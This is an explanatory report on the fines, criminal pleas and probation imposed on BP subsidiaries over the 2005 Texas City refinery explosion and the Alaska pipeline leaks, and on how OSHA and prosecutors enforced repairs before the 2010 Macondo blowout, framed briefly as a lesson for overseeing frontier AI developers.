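# BP's safety penalties before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and what they imply for overseeing AI developers

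## Who could punish BP, and with what?

BP is a British oil and gas company whose American subsidiaries ran refineries, pipelines and offshore wells. In the decade before April 2010, US authorities fined those subsidiaries and won criminal convictions against two of them, and courts placed both on probation. These penalties were mainly for an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which killed 15 workers in March 2005, and for leaks from corroded pipelines in Alaska in 2006. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out while the rig Deepwater Horizon was working on it. Eleven workers died, 17 were injured, and the well caused the largest marine oil spill in US history.

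Any explanation of why penalties for BP's earlier disasters did not prevent Deepwater Horizon has to start with the law, because each penalty bound a particular BP company and each authority had its own limits on what it could demand. Regulators of frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) may face the same pattern of lesser failures before a catastrophic one.

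### The four companies

The parent, BP p.l.c., operated in the United States through subsidiaries. Each was a legally separate company, and a fine or sentence applied to the company it named. BP Products North America ran refineries, including Texas City and one in Oregon, Ohio, near Toledo. BP Exploration (Alaska) ran oil fields and pipelines on Alaska's North Slope. BP Exploration and Production worked in the Gulf of Mexico and was the BP company that the Justice Department sued in December 2010 over the Macondo spill. BP America had its own subsidiaries, including one that traded propane.

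Three of the four were under some form of criminal supervision on the day of the blowout. BP's *20-F*, the annual report it filed with US securities regulators in March 2010, describes the status of each. BP Products was serving three years' probation under a plea a court accepted in March 2009. BP Exploration (Alaska) was in the third year of a three-year probation. BP America was under a three-year agreement with prosecutors over its propane trading. The filing lists no probation for BP Exploration and Production, the company responsible for Macondo.

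The conditions of the two probations were also local. BP Products had to comply with a repair agreement at Texas City and an order from the Texas environmental regulator. BP Exploration (Alaska) could ask the court to end its probation early if it replaced its oil transit lines, upgraded leak detection and improved its program for keeping pipelines sound.

Courts could impose wider conditions, and one had done so. Between 1993 and 1995 a drilling contractor on Endicott Island in Alaska injected waste oil and hazardous substances down the outer rims of wells. BP Exploration (Alaska) did not report it promptly, and pleaded guilty in September 1999. The February 2000 sentence, announced in the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration [Alaska] Sentenced for Environmental Crime* (2000), included five years' probation and an order to build an environmental management system for every BP site in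 the United States and the Gulf of Mexico that explored, drilled or produced oil. The Alaska conviction therefore reached BP's Gulf operations, but the order dealt with environmental management and not specifically with well control, and a five-year term from February 2000 would have ended in early 2005.

### What each authority could do

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, issued most of the fines against BP's refineries. The size of a fine depends on how the law classes the violation. In 2009 OSHA could charge up to $70,000 for each willful violation, which is one that an employer commits with intentional disregard for the law or plain indifference to employee safety. If an employer missed the deadline for correcting a hazard already cited, OSHA could issue a failure-to-abate notice and charge up to $7,000 for each day of delay. In October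 2009 it issued 270 of these notices at Texas City and charged each for 30 days, which came to $210,000 per notice and $56.7 million in total.

An employer could contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a separate body, and OSHA could not make the employer fix the hazard during the contest. Jordan Barab, OSHA's deputy head, asked for the power to do so in June 2010, in Senate testimony that OSHA published. He also told the senators that OSHA's rules had not applied on the Deepwater Horizon, which was technically a "vessel". The Coast Guard had authority over worker safety on mobile drilling rigs more than three miles from the coast, according to EHS Today's *House Hearing Raises Questions on Safety Protections for Offshore Oil Workers* (2010).

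Much of Barab's testimony concerned the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls or cuts, and companies usually measure it by injury rates. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and large releases from the equipment and operations of a hazardous plant or well. Texas City had failures of both kinds. One personal-safety failure was an accident in October 2008, recorded in OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*, in which a front-end loader fatally struck a contract worker and pinned the worker to the ground. The 2005 explosion was a process-safety failure. Hydrocarbon liquid and vapor escaped from a vent stack and ignited as a unit started up after maintenance.

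Good personal safety figures are a poor measure of explosion risk. Barab said that BP's own employees at Texas City had very good injury numbers before the explosion there in March 2005. At many refineries, contractors did much of the most dangerous work, but the operator's injury rates did not include contractors' injuries. All 15 people killed in the Texas City explosion were contract workers.

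The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, but its own power to fine for oil spills was small. In 2010 it could impose up to $16,000 a day, capped at $177,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil and Criminal Penalties Possibly Applicable to Parties Responsible* (2010), a legal survey for Congress. A court could impose much more, up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the cause was gross negligence or willful misconduct. A per-barrel penalty can be enormous after a large spill, but a regulator cannot use it against a badly run well that has not yet spilled.

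The EPA also investigated environmental crimes, which the Justice Department then prosecuted. A court could put a convicted company on probation, a period in which the company must meet conditions set by the court, usually including committing no further crime. For the Texas City explosion, prosecutors for the first time used a section of the Clean Air Act on accidental releases. The workplace-safety statute was weaker, since a willful violation that killed an employee carried at most six months in prison for a first offense.

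Instead of seeking a conviction, prosecutors could also defer prosecution, which means filing a charge and later dropping it if the company meets agreed conditions. BP America obtained such an agreement in October 2007 over its manipulation of the propane market, and it accepted responsibility for the conduct in a statement filed with the charge, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. BP America* case page. An independent monitor oversaw the company for three years, but only its commodity trading.

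In *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million in Environmental Crimes* (2007), the Department of Justice announced the propane agreement together with the Texas City and Alaska pleas, totaling about $373 million. Most of that, roughly $303 million, was for the propane settlement. The Texas City explosion and the Alaska pipeline leaks together accounted for $70 million.

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, oversees pipeline safety. It gave technical help to the criminal investigation in Alaska. In October 2007, BP announced that it would add regular cleaning and internal inspection to its corrosion program there, under terms that involved the department. In March 2009, the Justice Department sued BP Exploration (Alaska) for civil penalties, alleging violations of both pipeline-safety and environmental law.

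The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling. It could impose civil penalties of up to $35,000 a day, but generally only if it had notified the operator of a failure and the operator had not corrected it within a reasonable time. MMS could skip the waiting period if a failure threatened serious, irreparable or immediate harm. Its control over drilling permits was a much stronger tool. After the explosion, the Interior Secretary directed MMS to stop issuing permits for new offshore wells, according to the Department of the Interior's *Worker Health and Safety for Oil Spills*.

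The Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. It published its final report on Texas City in March 2007, with recommendations to the refinery and to BP's board of directors. Three years later, BP was still discussing with the investigators whether it had done enough for them to close the recommendations.

As a customer, the government can debar a company, which excludes it from new federal contracts for a set period. Suspension is the temporary form. The EPA distinguishes discretionary action, which an official begins by notice, from the ineligibility that follows by law from a conviction under the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act. BP Products and BP Exploration (Alaska) had been convicted under those two statutes, but the BP group as a whole could still win federal contracts in April 2010.

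### The sanctions before the blowout

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and become more severe if violations continue. The idea is that a small penalty is enough for the many companies that will correct a fault once a regulator points it out, and the threat of a heavier one restrains the rest. This requires a regulator that notices repeat violations and can impose heavier penalties. OSHA's dealings with Texas City appear at first to fit this description. In 2005 BP agreed to pay $102,500 over an accident that had killed two workers the previous year, and $21,361,500 over the explosion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to pay $21 million in Texas City refinery settlement* (2005). In 2009 OSHA proposed penalties of $87.4 million.

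The fine for each willful violation hardly changed, however. EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion* (2005) reported that OSHA cited 303 willful violations in 2005, which at $70,000 each would account for nearly the whole penalty. The 439 new willful violations in 2009 also carried fines of $70,000 each. The total grew because inspectors cited more violations and OSHA added daily fines for uncorrected hazards. BP had started at the statutory maximum, and the law gave OSHA no higher rate for a company that offended again.

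Fining a company for specific hazards may not get the same hazards fixed elsewhere in a plant. OSHA fined BP's Ohio refinery $2.4 million in April 2006 for hazards similar to those at Texas City, according to Spewing Forth's *$2.4 Million OSHA Fine For BP Ohio Refinery* (2006). Barab testified that BP fixed the cited problems, but inspectors later found the same ones in other units of the plant. In March 2010 OSHA proposed another $3,042,000 in fines.

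Outside the offshore regime, these were the main actions against the BP companies between 2000 and the blowout:

| Date | Company | Authority | Event | Sanction | Position on 20 April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2000 | BP Exploration (Alaska) | Department of Justice, federal court | Failure to report a contractor's waste disposal at Endicott | $500,000 fine; $6.5 million civil penalties; five years' probation | Civil penalties paid; probation term over |
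| 2005 | BP Products | OSHA | Accident at Texas City in 2004, two dead | $102,500 fine | Settled, according to Oil & Gas Journal |
| Sept 2005 | BP Products | OSHA | Texas City explosion, 15 dead | $21.4 million fine; repair agreement | Fine settled; repairs in dispute |
| April 2006 | BP Products | OSHA | Hazards at the Ohio refinery | $2.4 million fine | Not among the open cases listed by BP |
| Oct 2007 | BP Products | Department of Justice, federal court | Texas City explosion | $50 million fine; three years' probation | Fine paid; probation running since March 2009 |
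| Oct 2007 | BP Exploration (Alaska) | Department of Justice, federal court | Two pipeline leaks in 2006 | $20 million in fine, restitution and community payments; three years' probation | Payments agreed in the plea; probation running |
| Oct 2007 | BP America | Department of Justice, commodities regulator | Propane market manipulation | About $303 million; deferred prosecution | Payments agreed; agreement running |
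| March 2009 | BP Exploration (Alaska) | Department of Justice; State of Alaska | The 2006 leaks | Two civil suits for penalties, with damages also sought by the state | Both pending, according to BP |
| Oct 2009 | BP Products | OSHA | Unfinished repairs and new violations at Texas City | $87.4 million proposed | Contested and unpaid |
| By March 2010 | BP Products | Texas Attorney General | Air emissions at Texas City, 2005 to 2009 | Civil petition | Contested, according to BP |
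| March 2010 | BP Products and BP-Husky, the refinery's owner | OSHA | Hazards at the Ohio refinery | $3.04 million proposed | Contested and unpaid |

The contested $87.4 million in Texas City penalties fell to about $81 million in November 2009, when government lawyers found that a clerical error had duplicated 29 of the failure-to-abate items. BP also disputed the Ohio citations, and OSHRC's *Commission Issues Decision in BP Products North America, Inc., and BP-Husky Refining* records that 65 items went before a judge. After the Texas City correction, the OSHA penalties in the table total roughly $108 million, of which about $84 million was still in dispute when the well blew out. In August 2010, BP agreed to pay the largest part of the disputed amount, $50.6 million for the unfinished repairs at Texas City.

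## Did the workplace-safety fines get the Texas City refinery repaired?

BP repaired much of the Texas City refinery after the 2005 explosion, and by its own count completed about 660 required actions in four years. When the Macondo well blew out in April 2010, two large jobs were still unfinished. BP had not properly checked whether equipment across the refinery could safely release excess pressure, and it had not installed all the automatic controls that stop a process before it becomes dangerous. Both jobs addressed the kind of failure that caused the explosion. OSHA did not find these violations corrected until July 2012.

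### How the explosion happened

The explosion began on 23 March 2005 as workers were restarting the isomerization unit, which raised the octane of gasoline. The unit included the raffinate splitter, a tall distillation tower that separated ingredients of gasoline. According to course notes from Aalto University, an operator closed a valve through which liquid should have left the tower, and the tower then filled for more than three hours with nothing coming out.

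The operators could not tell from their instruments how full the tower was. At 1:04 p.m. it held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, according to the final report of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The operator's screen showed the flow of product leaving the unit but not the flow of liquid entering it. A level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were faulty before the restart. CSB investigators concluded that BP should not have started the tower in that condition, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*.

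Liquid backed up into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure until three relief valves opened. A relief valve lets fluid out when the pressure passes a set limit, so that equipment doesn't burst. These valves discharged into a blowdown drum, which collected the fluid and vented it through a stack to the open air. The drum had a high-level alarm, but the alarm's float had corroded and had a hole in it. The drum overfilled, and at about 1:20 p.m. hydrocarbons erupted from the stack like a geyser, according to CSB's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* (2007).

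The liquid evaporated as it fell and formed a flammable cloud. The most likely ignition source was a diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum, although BP's own *Texas City investigation report* did not identify a single source among the many vehicles and trailers nearby.

BP had placed contractors' office trailers as close as 121 feet to the drum. All 15 people who died were in or near the trailers, and at least 170 others were injured. The blast damaged or destroyed 40 trailers, including one 600 feet away.

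Working level instruments, an automatic cutoff or a safer relief system might have stopped the accident. Moving the trailers would probably have saved most of the people who died, though it would not have prevented an explosion. OSHA's first settlement with BP covered all four measures, and BP moved the trailers long before it finished the engineering work.

### The 2005 settlement

OSHA and BP signed the settlement on 22 September 2005, the day OSHA made its citations public. BP agreed to pay the $21.4 million fine within 45 days. It admitted no violation but gave up its right to contest the citations, so they became final. This later allowed OSHA to fine BP for each day that work was left undone.

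Most of the cited items concerned hazards that BP had already removed. OSHA's *Settlement Agreement* sorts the 301 items in the longest citation by how BP was to correct them. BP addressed 108 by shutting down the isomerization unit, 7 by taking the unit's blowdown stack out of service, and 173 by moving the contractors' trailers and the electrical equipment attached to them. When the two sides signed, OSHA accepted BP's assurance that these 288 items had been corrected. EHS Today reported that more than half of the fine was for electrical equipment unsuited to places where flammable vapor may collect.

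These early changes still protected people. BP barred the use of office trailers within 500 feet of blowdown stacks and flares, and leased a building in downtown Texas City for employees who did not need to work at the refinery, according to Oil & Gas Journal. It also moved about 190 people from trailers into other buildings.

The slower work was a review of process safety across the whole refinery. BP had to hire outside experts, subject to OSHA's approval, to audit the plant against the industry's best practice. The audit had to check whether individual pieces of equipment had adequate pressure relief. It also had to cover safety instrumented systems, which are automatic controls that detect an abnormal condition and return the process to a safe state before anything escapes.

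The experts were to report over two years and put the most urgent dangers to workers first. BP had to carry out "all feasible recommendations" and explain in writing any that it rejected. OSHA and the union's representative then had 15 business days to respond. Another expert was to study how managers and workers communicated about safety. Every six months for three years, BP also had to send OSHA its injury logs and reports of process-safety incidents, including near misses.

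The settlement set dates for the experts' reports but no single date by which BP had to finish the work they recommended. The settlement was to expire after four years, or earlier if BP certified that the work was complete. OSHA treated the expiry date, 22 September 2009, as the deadline for everything. Michael Taylor, a lawyer who represents employers, later advised companies to get an explicit completion date written into any such settlement. Regulators have as much reason to want one. The settlement also lacked dates for each stage of the engineering work, so OSHA had no early missed deadline to act on.

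### Four more deaths, and a late inspection

In June 2006 the outside experts recommended that BP adopt an industry standard for safety instrumented systems. The standard covers how a company decides which automatic protections a process needs, and how it installs and maintains them. BP was still working to adopt the standard when the settlement expired more than three years later.

OSHA's timeline lists four more fatal accidents at the refinery during those years. In July 2006 a contract worker died after being crushed between a scissor lift and a pipe rack. In June 2007 another contract worker was electrocuted while repairing a light circuit. In January 2008 the top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed a BP employee. The fourth was the front-end loader accident in October 2008.

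Only the January 2008 death clearly resulted from a failure of process safety, and OSHA issued four citations for it under its process-safety standard. The other three resulted from failures of personal safety. OSHA's timeline lists no later explosion on the scale of the one in March 2005, but that is weak evidence of improvement because such explosions are rare even at badly run refineries.

OSHA had neglected process safety too. In March 2007 the CSB faulted it for not enforcing its process-safety standard at plants such as Texas City and for focusing inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). OSHA began a national program of refinery inspections that June.

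OSHA began its full check on the Texas City settlement only on 4 May 2009, less than five months before the settlement expired. On 3 August, OSHA's area director, Mark Briggs, warned the refinery's manager that BP had departed from industry standards on pressure relief valves. He wrote that BP had not decided which layers of protection it needed for some hazards, and that for others it had decided but the instruments were missing or not working. ABC13's *BP asks for more time to make plant improvements* reported the letter and BP's reply that it had completed more than 550 actions and was in full compliance.

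On 21 September, the day before the settlement expired, BP petitioned to change its deadlines. OSHA rejected an amended version of the petition on 15 October and issued the largest set of penalties in its history two weeks later.

### How OSHA arrived at $87.43 million

OSHA issued the 270 failure-to-abate notices for work that the 2005 settlement required and BP had not done. The 439 new willful violations were breaches of OSHA's process-safety standard. This table is based on a breakdown published by PropertyCasualty360, and the last column removes the notices that OSHA had issued twice by mistake.

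| What OSHA alleged | Number | Penalty for each | Proposed in October 2009 | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-relief studies not done | 28 | $7,000 × 30 days | $5,880,000 | $5,880,000 |
| Safety-instrument standard not implemented | 242 | $7,000 × 30 days | $50,820,000 | $44,730,000 |
| Deficient relief devices (new) | 411 | $70,000 | $28,770,000 | $28,770,000 |
| Operating limits missing from procedures (new) | 28 | $70,000 | $1,960,000 | $1,960,000 |
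| Total | 709 | | $87,430,000 | $81,340,000 |

The notices made up $56.7 million of the October total and the new violations $30.73 million. The 29 duplicate notices all concerned safety instruments. Each carried a $210,000 penalty, so removing them cut $6.09 million and left 241 notices worth $50.61 million.

OSHA's area director set all 709 penalties at the legal maximum because BP knew the hazards and the rules, and because of what had already happened at the site. Since the rates were capped, he could raise the total only by counting more violations or more days.

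OSHA had a lot of discretion over how many notices to issue. The 270 notices came from just two provisions of the 2005 settlement, because OSHA counted the missing relief studies by process unit and the missing safety instruments by piece of equipment or identified risk. If it had issued one notice for each provision, the penalty for 30 days would have been $420,000. Counting each instance produced a sum far above the agency's usual range. Before 2009, its largest fine against any company other than BP was $11.55 million.

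OSHA charged for 30 days, although 37 had passed between the deadline and the notices. On the corrected count, each further day would have cost BP about $1.7 million. A full year would have cost roughly $616 million, more than the $500 million that BP later set aside for the repairs. A daily fine can therefore exceed the cost of repairs, even with a modest legal maximum, if the regulator counts each hazard separately and keeps charging.

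OSHA's *Notice of Failure to Abate Alleged Violation* (2009) warned of further penalties if BP did not act. The notices also called for plans to repair the relief equipment and install the safety instruments within 120 days, by 26 February 2010, almost two months before the Macondo blowout. But BP's challenge put the penalties and the new deadlines on hold.

### BP's argument that it had complied

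BP disputed all the penalties before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. The refinery's manager, Keith Casey, said that BP was in full compliance with the 2005 settlement and that OSHA should have waited for the commission to consider the matter (Dittrick, 2009, *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*).

BP (2012) later said that it had completed about 660 actions by the September 2009 deadline, and that its petition concerned only five of them, which involved relief valves and safety control systems. It also said it had spent more than $1 billion on safety and infrastructure at the refinery between 2005 and 2009.

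BP's five unfinished actions and OSHA's 270 notices covered much the same work. A single action, such as adopting the safety-instrument standard, applied to equipment all over the refinery, and OSHA counted each place where the work was unfinished. By BP's count, less than 1% of the task remained. That figure is misleading if BP counted moving a trailer the same as fitting automatic controls across a refinery.

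The engineering is a better guide to how dangerous the gaps were, because neither count measures that. OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* lists examples of the protection that BP still had to assess. One is a reliable way to prevent liquid from overfilling a vessel, which is what went wrong in 2005.

OSHA inspectors found that BP had made many safety changes at the refinery but had failed to meet several extremely important terms of the settlement, according to the US Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010). When he announced the fines, Jordan Barab, then OSHA's acting head, said that the number of life-threatening problems still outstanding showed "a systemic safety problem in this refinery", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Slammed with $87 Million Penalty, Largest OSHA Fine Ever* (2009).

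BP's position was stronger on how much pressure could acceptably be lost in the pipe between a vessel and its relief valve. OSHA maintained that a loss of more than 3% of the pressure at which the valve opens broke the process-safety standard, while BP argued that losses of up to 5% were acceptable. The standard requires companies to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practice", which leaves room for engineers to disagree about a particular valve.

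### What the 2010 agreement added

BP and OSHA settled the failure-to-abate notices on 12 August 2010, almost four months after the Macondo blowout. BP dropped its challenge to them and agreed to pay the full $50.61 million. The 439 willful citations remained in dispute.

The new agreement was far more specific than the one from 2005. BP had to allocate $500 million to the work, with the support of BP America's board, and provide more if that was not enough. It had to evaluate pressure relief for the equipment in all 28 process units on a fixed schedule. For each unit, it also had to carry out a layer of protection analysis, which estimates how likely an accident is and whether there are enough independent safeguards to prevent it.

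OSHA also secured rules for hazards that these studies uncovered. The agreement measured missing protection in "credits", each equal to a tenfold reduction in the probability of an accident or a comparable reduction in its consequences. If a hazard needed three or more credits, which means at least a thousandfold reduction in risk, BP had to:

- tell OSHA within 24 hours of confirming the hazard;
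- start temporary protective measures within 72 hours of identifying it;
- reduce the shortfall to no more than two credits within 90 days, or shut the process down.

BP could propose an alternative to a shutdown, but could use it only if OSHA did not object. The 2005 settlement had no comparable rule for stopping a process that was too dangerous to run before permanent repairs were finished.

OSHA could also follow the work much more closely. From October 2010, BP had to send detailed quarterly progress reports and explain any delay. Independent experts audited its progress, and OSHA inspected the site regularly. The refinery's head met regularly with OSHA's area director, and OSHA could raise concerns with senior executives and the boards through a BP vice president who served as liaison.

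The agreement was more lenient in one respect. If BP missed a date for correcting a deficient relief system, OSHA could issue a new citation but could not impose the daily failure-to-abate penalty. Many installation dates also fell after the agreement ended on 12 March 2012, because BP could safely install much of the equipment only when a unit was shut down for scheduled maintenance. OSHA's original notices had given BP 120 days, which was probably unrealistic for this kind of work.

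Even perfect enforcement of the agreement would have come too late to prevent the Macondo blowout. The agreement's engineering requirements also applied only to the Texas City refinery, although the liaison gave OSHA a new channel to BP's leadership.

### The remaining citations and the repairs

In July 2012 BP agreed to pay $13,027,000 to settle 409 of the 439 willful citations. The proposed fines for those 409, at $70,000 each, totaled $28.63 million, so BP settled for about 45% of that amount.

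According to *Remarks of Jordan Barab* (Barab, 2012), 57 of the original 439 citations stayed willful and 31 became "serious", a lesser class. OSHA combined 61 into 34 repeat citations and 150 into 92 unclassified ones. It withdrew 110, and 30 remained in dispute.

OSHA withdrew 110 of the willful violations it had announced in 2009, about a quarter of the total, which lends some support to BP's decision to contest the penalties. BP produced documents showing that some of the equipment was exempt from the process-safety standard, was out of service during the inspection or already met accepted engineering practice. OSHA and outside experts checked the documents and agreed. By contrast, BP paid the full penalty for all of the failure-to-abate notices except the duplicates.

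The 30 open citations concerned relief valves with pressure losses between 3% and 5%, the range BP and OSHA disagreed about. OSHA was litigating the same question in its case against BP's Ohio refinery. A judge in that case reduced the penalties from about $3 million to about $80,000, according to Safety News Alert's *Judge reduces BP penalties for OSHA violations from $3M to $80K*.

By July 2012 OSHA had reinspected the refinery and found that BP had corrected all the failure-to-abate violations under the 2010 agreement. BP said it had finished the agreed work on schedule in March. It had until the end of 2012 to correct everything else the new settlement covered, according to the US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* (2012). Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Settles Most Texas City PSM Citations* (2012) noted that BP was already planning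 to sell the refinery.

BP's three OSHA settlements over the explosion and its aftermath came to about $85 million, but BP had paid only the first $21.4 million before the Macondo blowout. It is hard to tell how much of the later repair work was due to the money, because the $50.6 million penalty came in the same agreement as the fixed schedules, outside audits and shutdown rule, and BP signed it during the political and legal crisis over the Gulf spill. The fine's effect is somewhat easier to judge in the first settlement. BP paid a record fine at the start and quickly removed the hazards it could fix by moving trailers or closing a unit, but four years later it still had not finished the relief studies or the safety instruments.

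## What did the environmental cases over Texas City require of BP?

While OSHA pressed for repairs at Texas City, the Justice Department prosecuted BP Products for the same explosion under the Clean Air Act. The company pleaded guilty to a felony, paid a $50 million fine and went on probation for three years. Apart from the standard ban on further crimes, the main conditions of probation were that BP keep two agreements it had already made, one with OSHA and one with Texas. The sentence ordered no new repairs at the refinery. Seven months into the probation, OSHA alleged that BP had broken their agreement, but the Justice Department never asked the court to revoke the probation.

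### The package of October 2007

The Justice Department announced the Texas City plea on 25 October 2007, together with the Alaska plea and the propane settlement. Of the $373 million total, $303 million was for rigging the propane market, $50 million was for Texas City and $20 million was for Alaska, so less than a fifth concerned safety or pollution.

In February 2004, traders at a subsidiary of BP America bought more propane than was available in the pipeline system supplying much of the Northeast and Midwest. Buyers who needed propane at the end of the month had to pay BP's price, and they lost more than $53 million, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors charged BP America with conspiring to violate commodities law and to commit mail and wire fraud, but deferred the prosecution for three years. BP America admitted the offenses, The American Lawyer (2008) reported. It had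 to cooperate with an independent monitor and with the continuing investigation of its traders. A grand jury indicted four of them on the day the agreement was announced. BP America also paid about $53 million in restitution, a $100 million criminal penalty, $25 million to a consumer fraud fund and a $125 million civil penalty to the commodities regulator.

BP therefore paid about six times as much for the propane scheme as for an explosion that killed 15 people. One likely reason is that federal law ties the largest criminal fines to money gained or lost. Prosecutors could estimate the propane buyers' losses fairly easily but had great trouble doing the same for the explosion.

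### What BP admitted

In *United States v. BP Products North America Inc*, federal judge Lee Rosenthal (2009) described the long dispute over the sentence for a single count, which covered January 1999 to the day of the explosion. Prosecutors alleged that BP Products had knowingly broken two of the EPA's rules for preventing accidental chemical releases, by not establishing and following written procedures for keeping its equipment sound and by not warning contractors about the danger of fire and explosion near their trailers.

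OSHA's process-safety rules are very similar to the EPA's. Prosecutors used the EPA's rules because breaking OSHA's could not lead to a felony conviction and carried a lower standard fine.

BP Products admitted that it had started the unit knowing that the alarms were uninspected. Operators commonly overfilled the tower during startups, and they sent vapor to the blowdown stack when written procedures called for a flare, which burns the vapor off. An inspection in April 2003 had found parts of the blowdown system corroded or not working, but BP kept using it. Since at least 1999, the company had also failed to check whether the stack could handle the flow it might receive.

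All of this conduct took place in the isomerization unit. The CSB and a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker had both criticized budget cuts by the parent company in London, but the charge did not cover those cuts.

### How prosecutors arrived at $50 million

The standard maximum fine for a company convicted of a federal felony was $500,000. A court could impose a larger fine, up to twice the financial gain from the offense or twice the financial loss to others, unless calculating the amount would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing.

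Prosecutors set the fine at twice what they estimated BP had saved by not making changes at the isomerization unit before the explosion. After the explosion, BP spent $50 million replacing 11 other blowdown stacks and $33 million on an off-site building for contractors. Prosecutors estimated the unit's share of these costs and concluded that BP had saved about $25 million by not making the same changes there earlier. The resulting $50 million fine was the largest criminal fine under the Clean Air Act at the time.

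Prosecutors admitted the estimate favored their own side. The law had not required BP to make either improvement, and a prosecutor told Rosenthal that "we have stretched the facts as far as we think we can." BP Products agreed to the figure for the plea but maintained that prosecutors could not have proved it at trial.

A fine of twice the savings is a weak deterrent by itself. A company that expects to save $25 million by putting off a repair would lose money on average only if it had more than a 50% chance of paying the $50 million fine. BP also paid more than $1.6 billion to settle about 4,000 civil claims from the explosion, which was more than 32 times the criminal fine.

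### The victims' case for a larger fine

BP Products entered its plea in February 2008, but Judge Rosenthal did not accept it until 12 March 2009. Part of the delay arose because prosecutors had obtained a sealed order in October 2007 that let them make the deal before consulting the victims. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2008 that this violated the Crime Victims' Rights Act. It did not throw out the plea, but told Rosenthal to consider the victims' objections carefully. In all, 134 people filed statements about how the explosion had affected them, and ten spoke in court.

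The victims' lawyers argued that the fine was far too low and proposed several other ways to calculate it. The table gives the doubled amount under each method.

| Basis for the fine | Gain or loss | Doubled | Rosenthal's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings in the isomerization unit (the plea) | $25 million | $50 million | Reasonable estimate |
| The same savings in all 29 refining units | $725 million | $1.45 billion | No evidence that the units had the same faults |
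| Savings from not bringing the whole refinery into compliance | $450 million | $900 million | The charge covered one unit, and not every fault elsewhere was a crime |
| Refinery profits in the 14 months before the explosion | $1 billion | $2 billion | The refinery stayed about as profitable after the unit closed |
| A lawyer's estimate of victims' financial losses | Over $200 million | Over $400 million | Extrapolated from a subset of victims with very different injuries |
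| Civil settlements | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion | Included pain and suffering and punitive damages |

Rosenthal tested whether a court could measure the victims' losses. She invited their lawyers to submit figures for up to 50 people, including everyone who had died. They sent figures for 28, including only four of the dead, and claimed losses of $102 million. Prosecutors and BP found serious errors in the figures. Several people listed as having lost decades of wages had gone back to work at higher pay. The lawyers had put one victim's medical bills at $3.9 million, but compensation records showed $521,000.

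BP also argued that its crime was only one of many causes of the explosion, along with poor supervision, miscommunication and tired workers. Rosenthal thought that after a trial, a judge would probably find the calculation too complicated because there were so many victims and so much was in dispute. If so, the maximum fine would fall to $500,000, or 1% of what BP had agreed to pay.

She could not raise the fine, because under this kind of plea agreement a judge may only accept or reject the whole deal. If she had rejected it, BP could have withdrawn its guilty plea. A rejection might also have achieved little, as the prosecution of Exxon over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill showed. In April 1991 a court in Alaska rejected a $100 million fine as too low to deter spills. Six months later it approved a deal in which Exxon paid a $25 million fine and $100 million in restitution.

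### BP's record

The victims also complained that prosecutors had understated BP's past offenses. Counting the parent company and its affiliates worldwide, they listed at least nine cases of fines for safety violations, 14 environmental crimes and five cases of fraud. BP Products replied that it had no criminal history of its own, although it acknowledged crimes by affiliates. The victims eventually conceded that prosecutors had reported the record of the company they charged, and that prosecutors decide whom to charge.

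A court could therefore treat BP Products as a first offender even though BP Exploration (Alaska) had a conviction from 1999. Rosenthal considered the refining company's own history of poor process safety at Texas City and elsewhere, and cited OSHA's 2006 fine at the Ohio refinery. But she found no legal ground for rejecting the plea over the conduct of other BP companies.

The agreement also protected the parent company and affiliates from prosecution for offenses related to the explosion that the government already knew about and had evidence of. It did not protect individuals or cover any crime committed after the explosion.

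### Probation on existing terms

BP Products' probation terms included two agreements it had signed before the plea, the 2005 settlement with OSHA and a May 2006 order from the Texas environmental regulator. The Texas order imposed a $336,556 penalty and required BP to reduce emissions from its flares by 2011. BP estimated that complying would cost $15 million for the OSHA settlement and $250 million for the Texas order. In August 2010 BP had to set aside $500 million to finish the OSHA work, so its OSHA estimate was very low, though it may have left out projects that BP was already running.

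Probation did strengthen the threat of punishment if BP broke its settlement with OSHA. Before the plea, OSHA could ask an appeals court to hold the company in contempt. After the plea, the Justice Department could also allege a probation violation, and a judge would need to find only that a violation was more likely than not. The judge could then extend the probation, add conditions or resentence BP.

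The prospect of losing the plea deal already had some effect on BP. In 2007 OSHA found that BP had not hired its outside auditor, AcuTech, to check pressure relief on individual pieces of equipment, although the settlement required this. Prosecutors warned BP that noncompliance would threaten the plea deal. In January 2008 BP agreed to hire another expert to audit the relief systems, with a focus on two units.

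The victims wanted an independent monitor as well, because they did not trust OSHA to enforce the settlement. Their expert, Michael Sawyer, reported that BP sometimes marked a problem as "closed" when it had only scheduled the repair. BP had dealt with six of 112 high-risk relief valves that vented to the open air. It did not expect to finish installing safety instrumented systems until the end of 2012. AcuTech had inspected the refinery only for its first report and relied on information from BP for its later progress reports.

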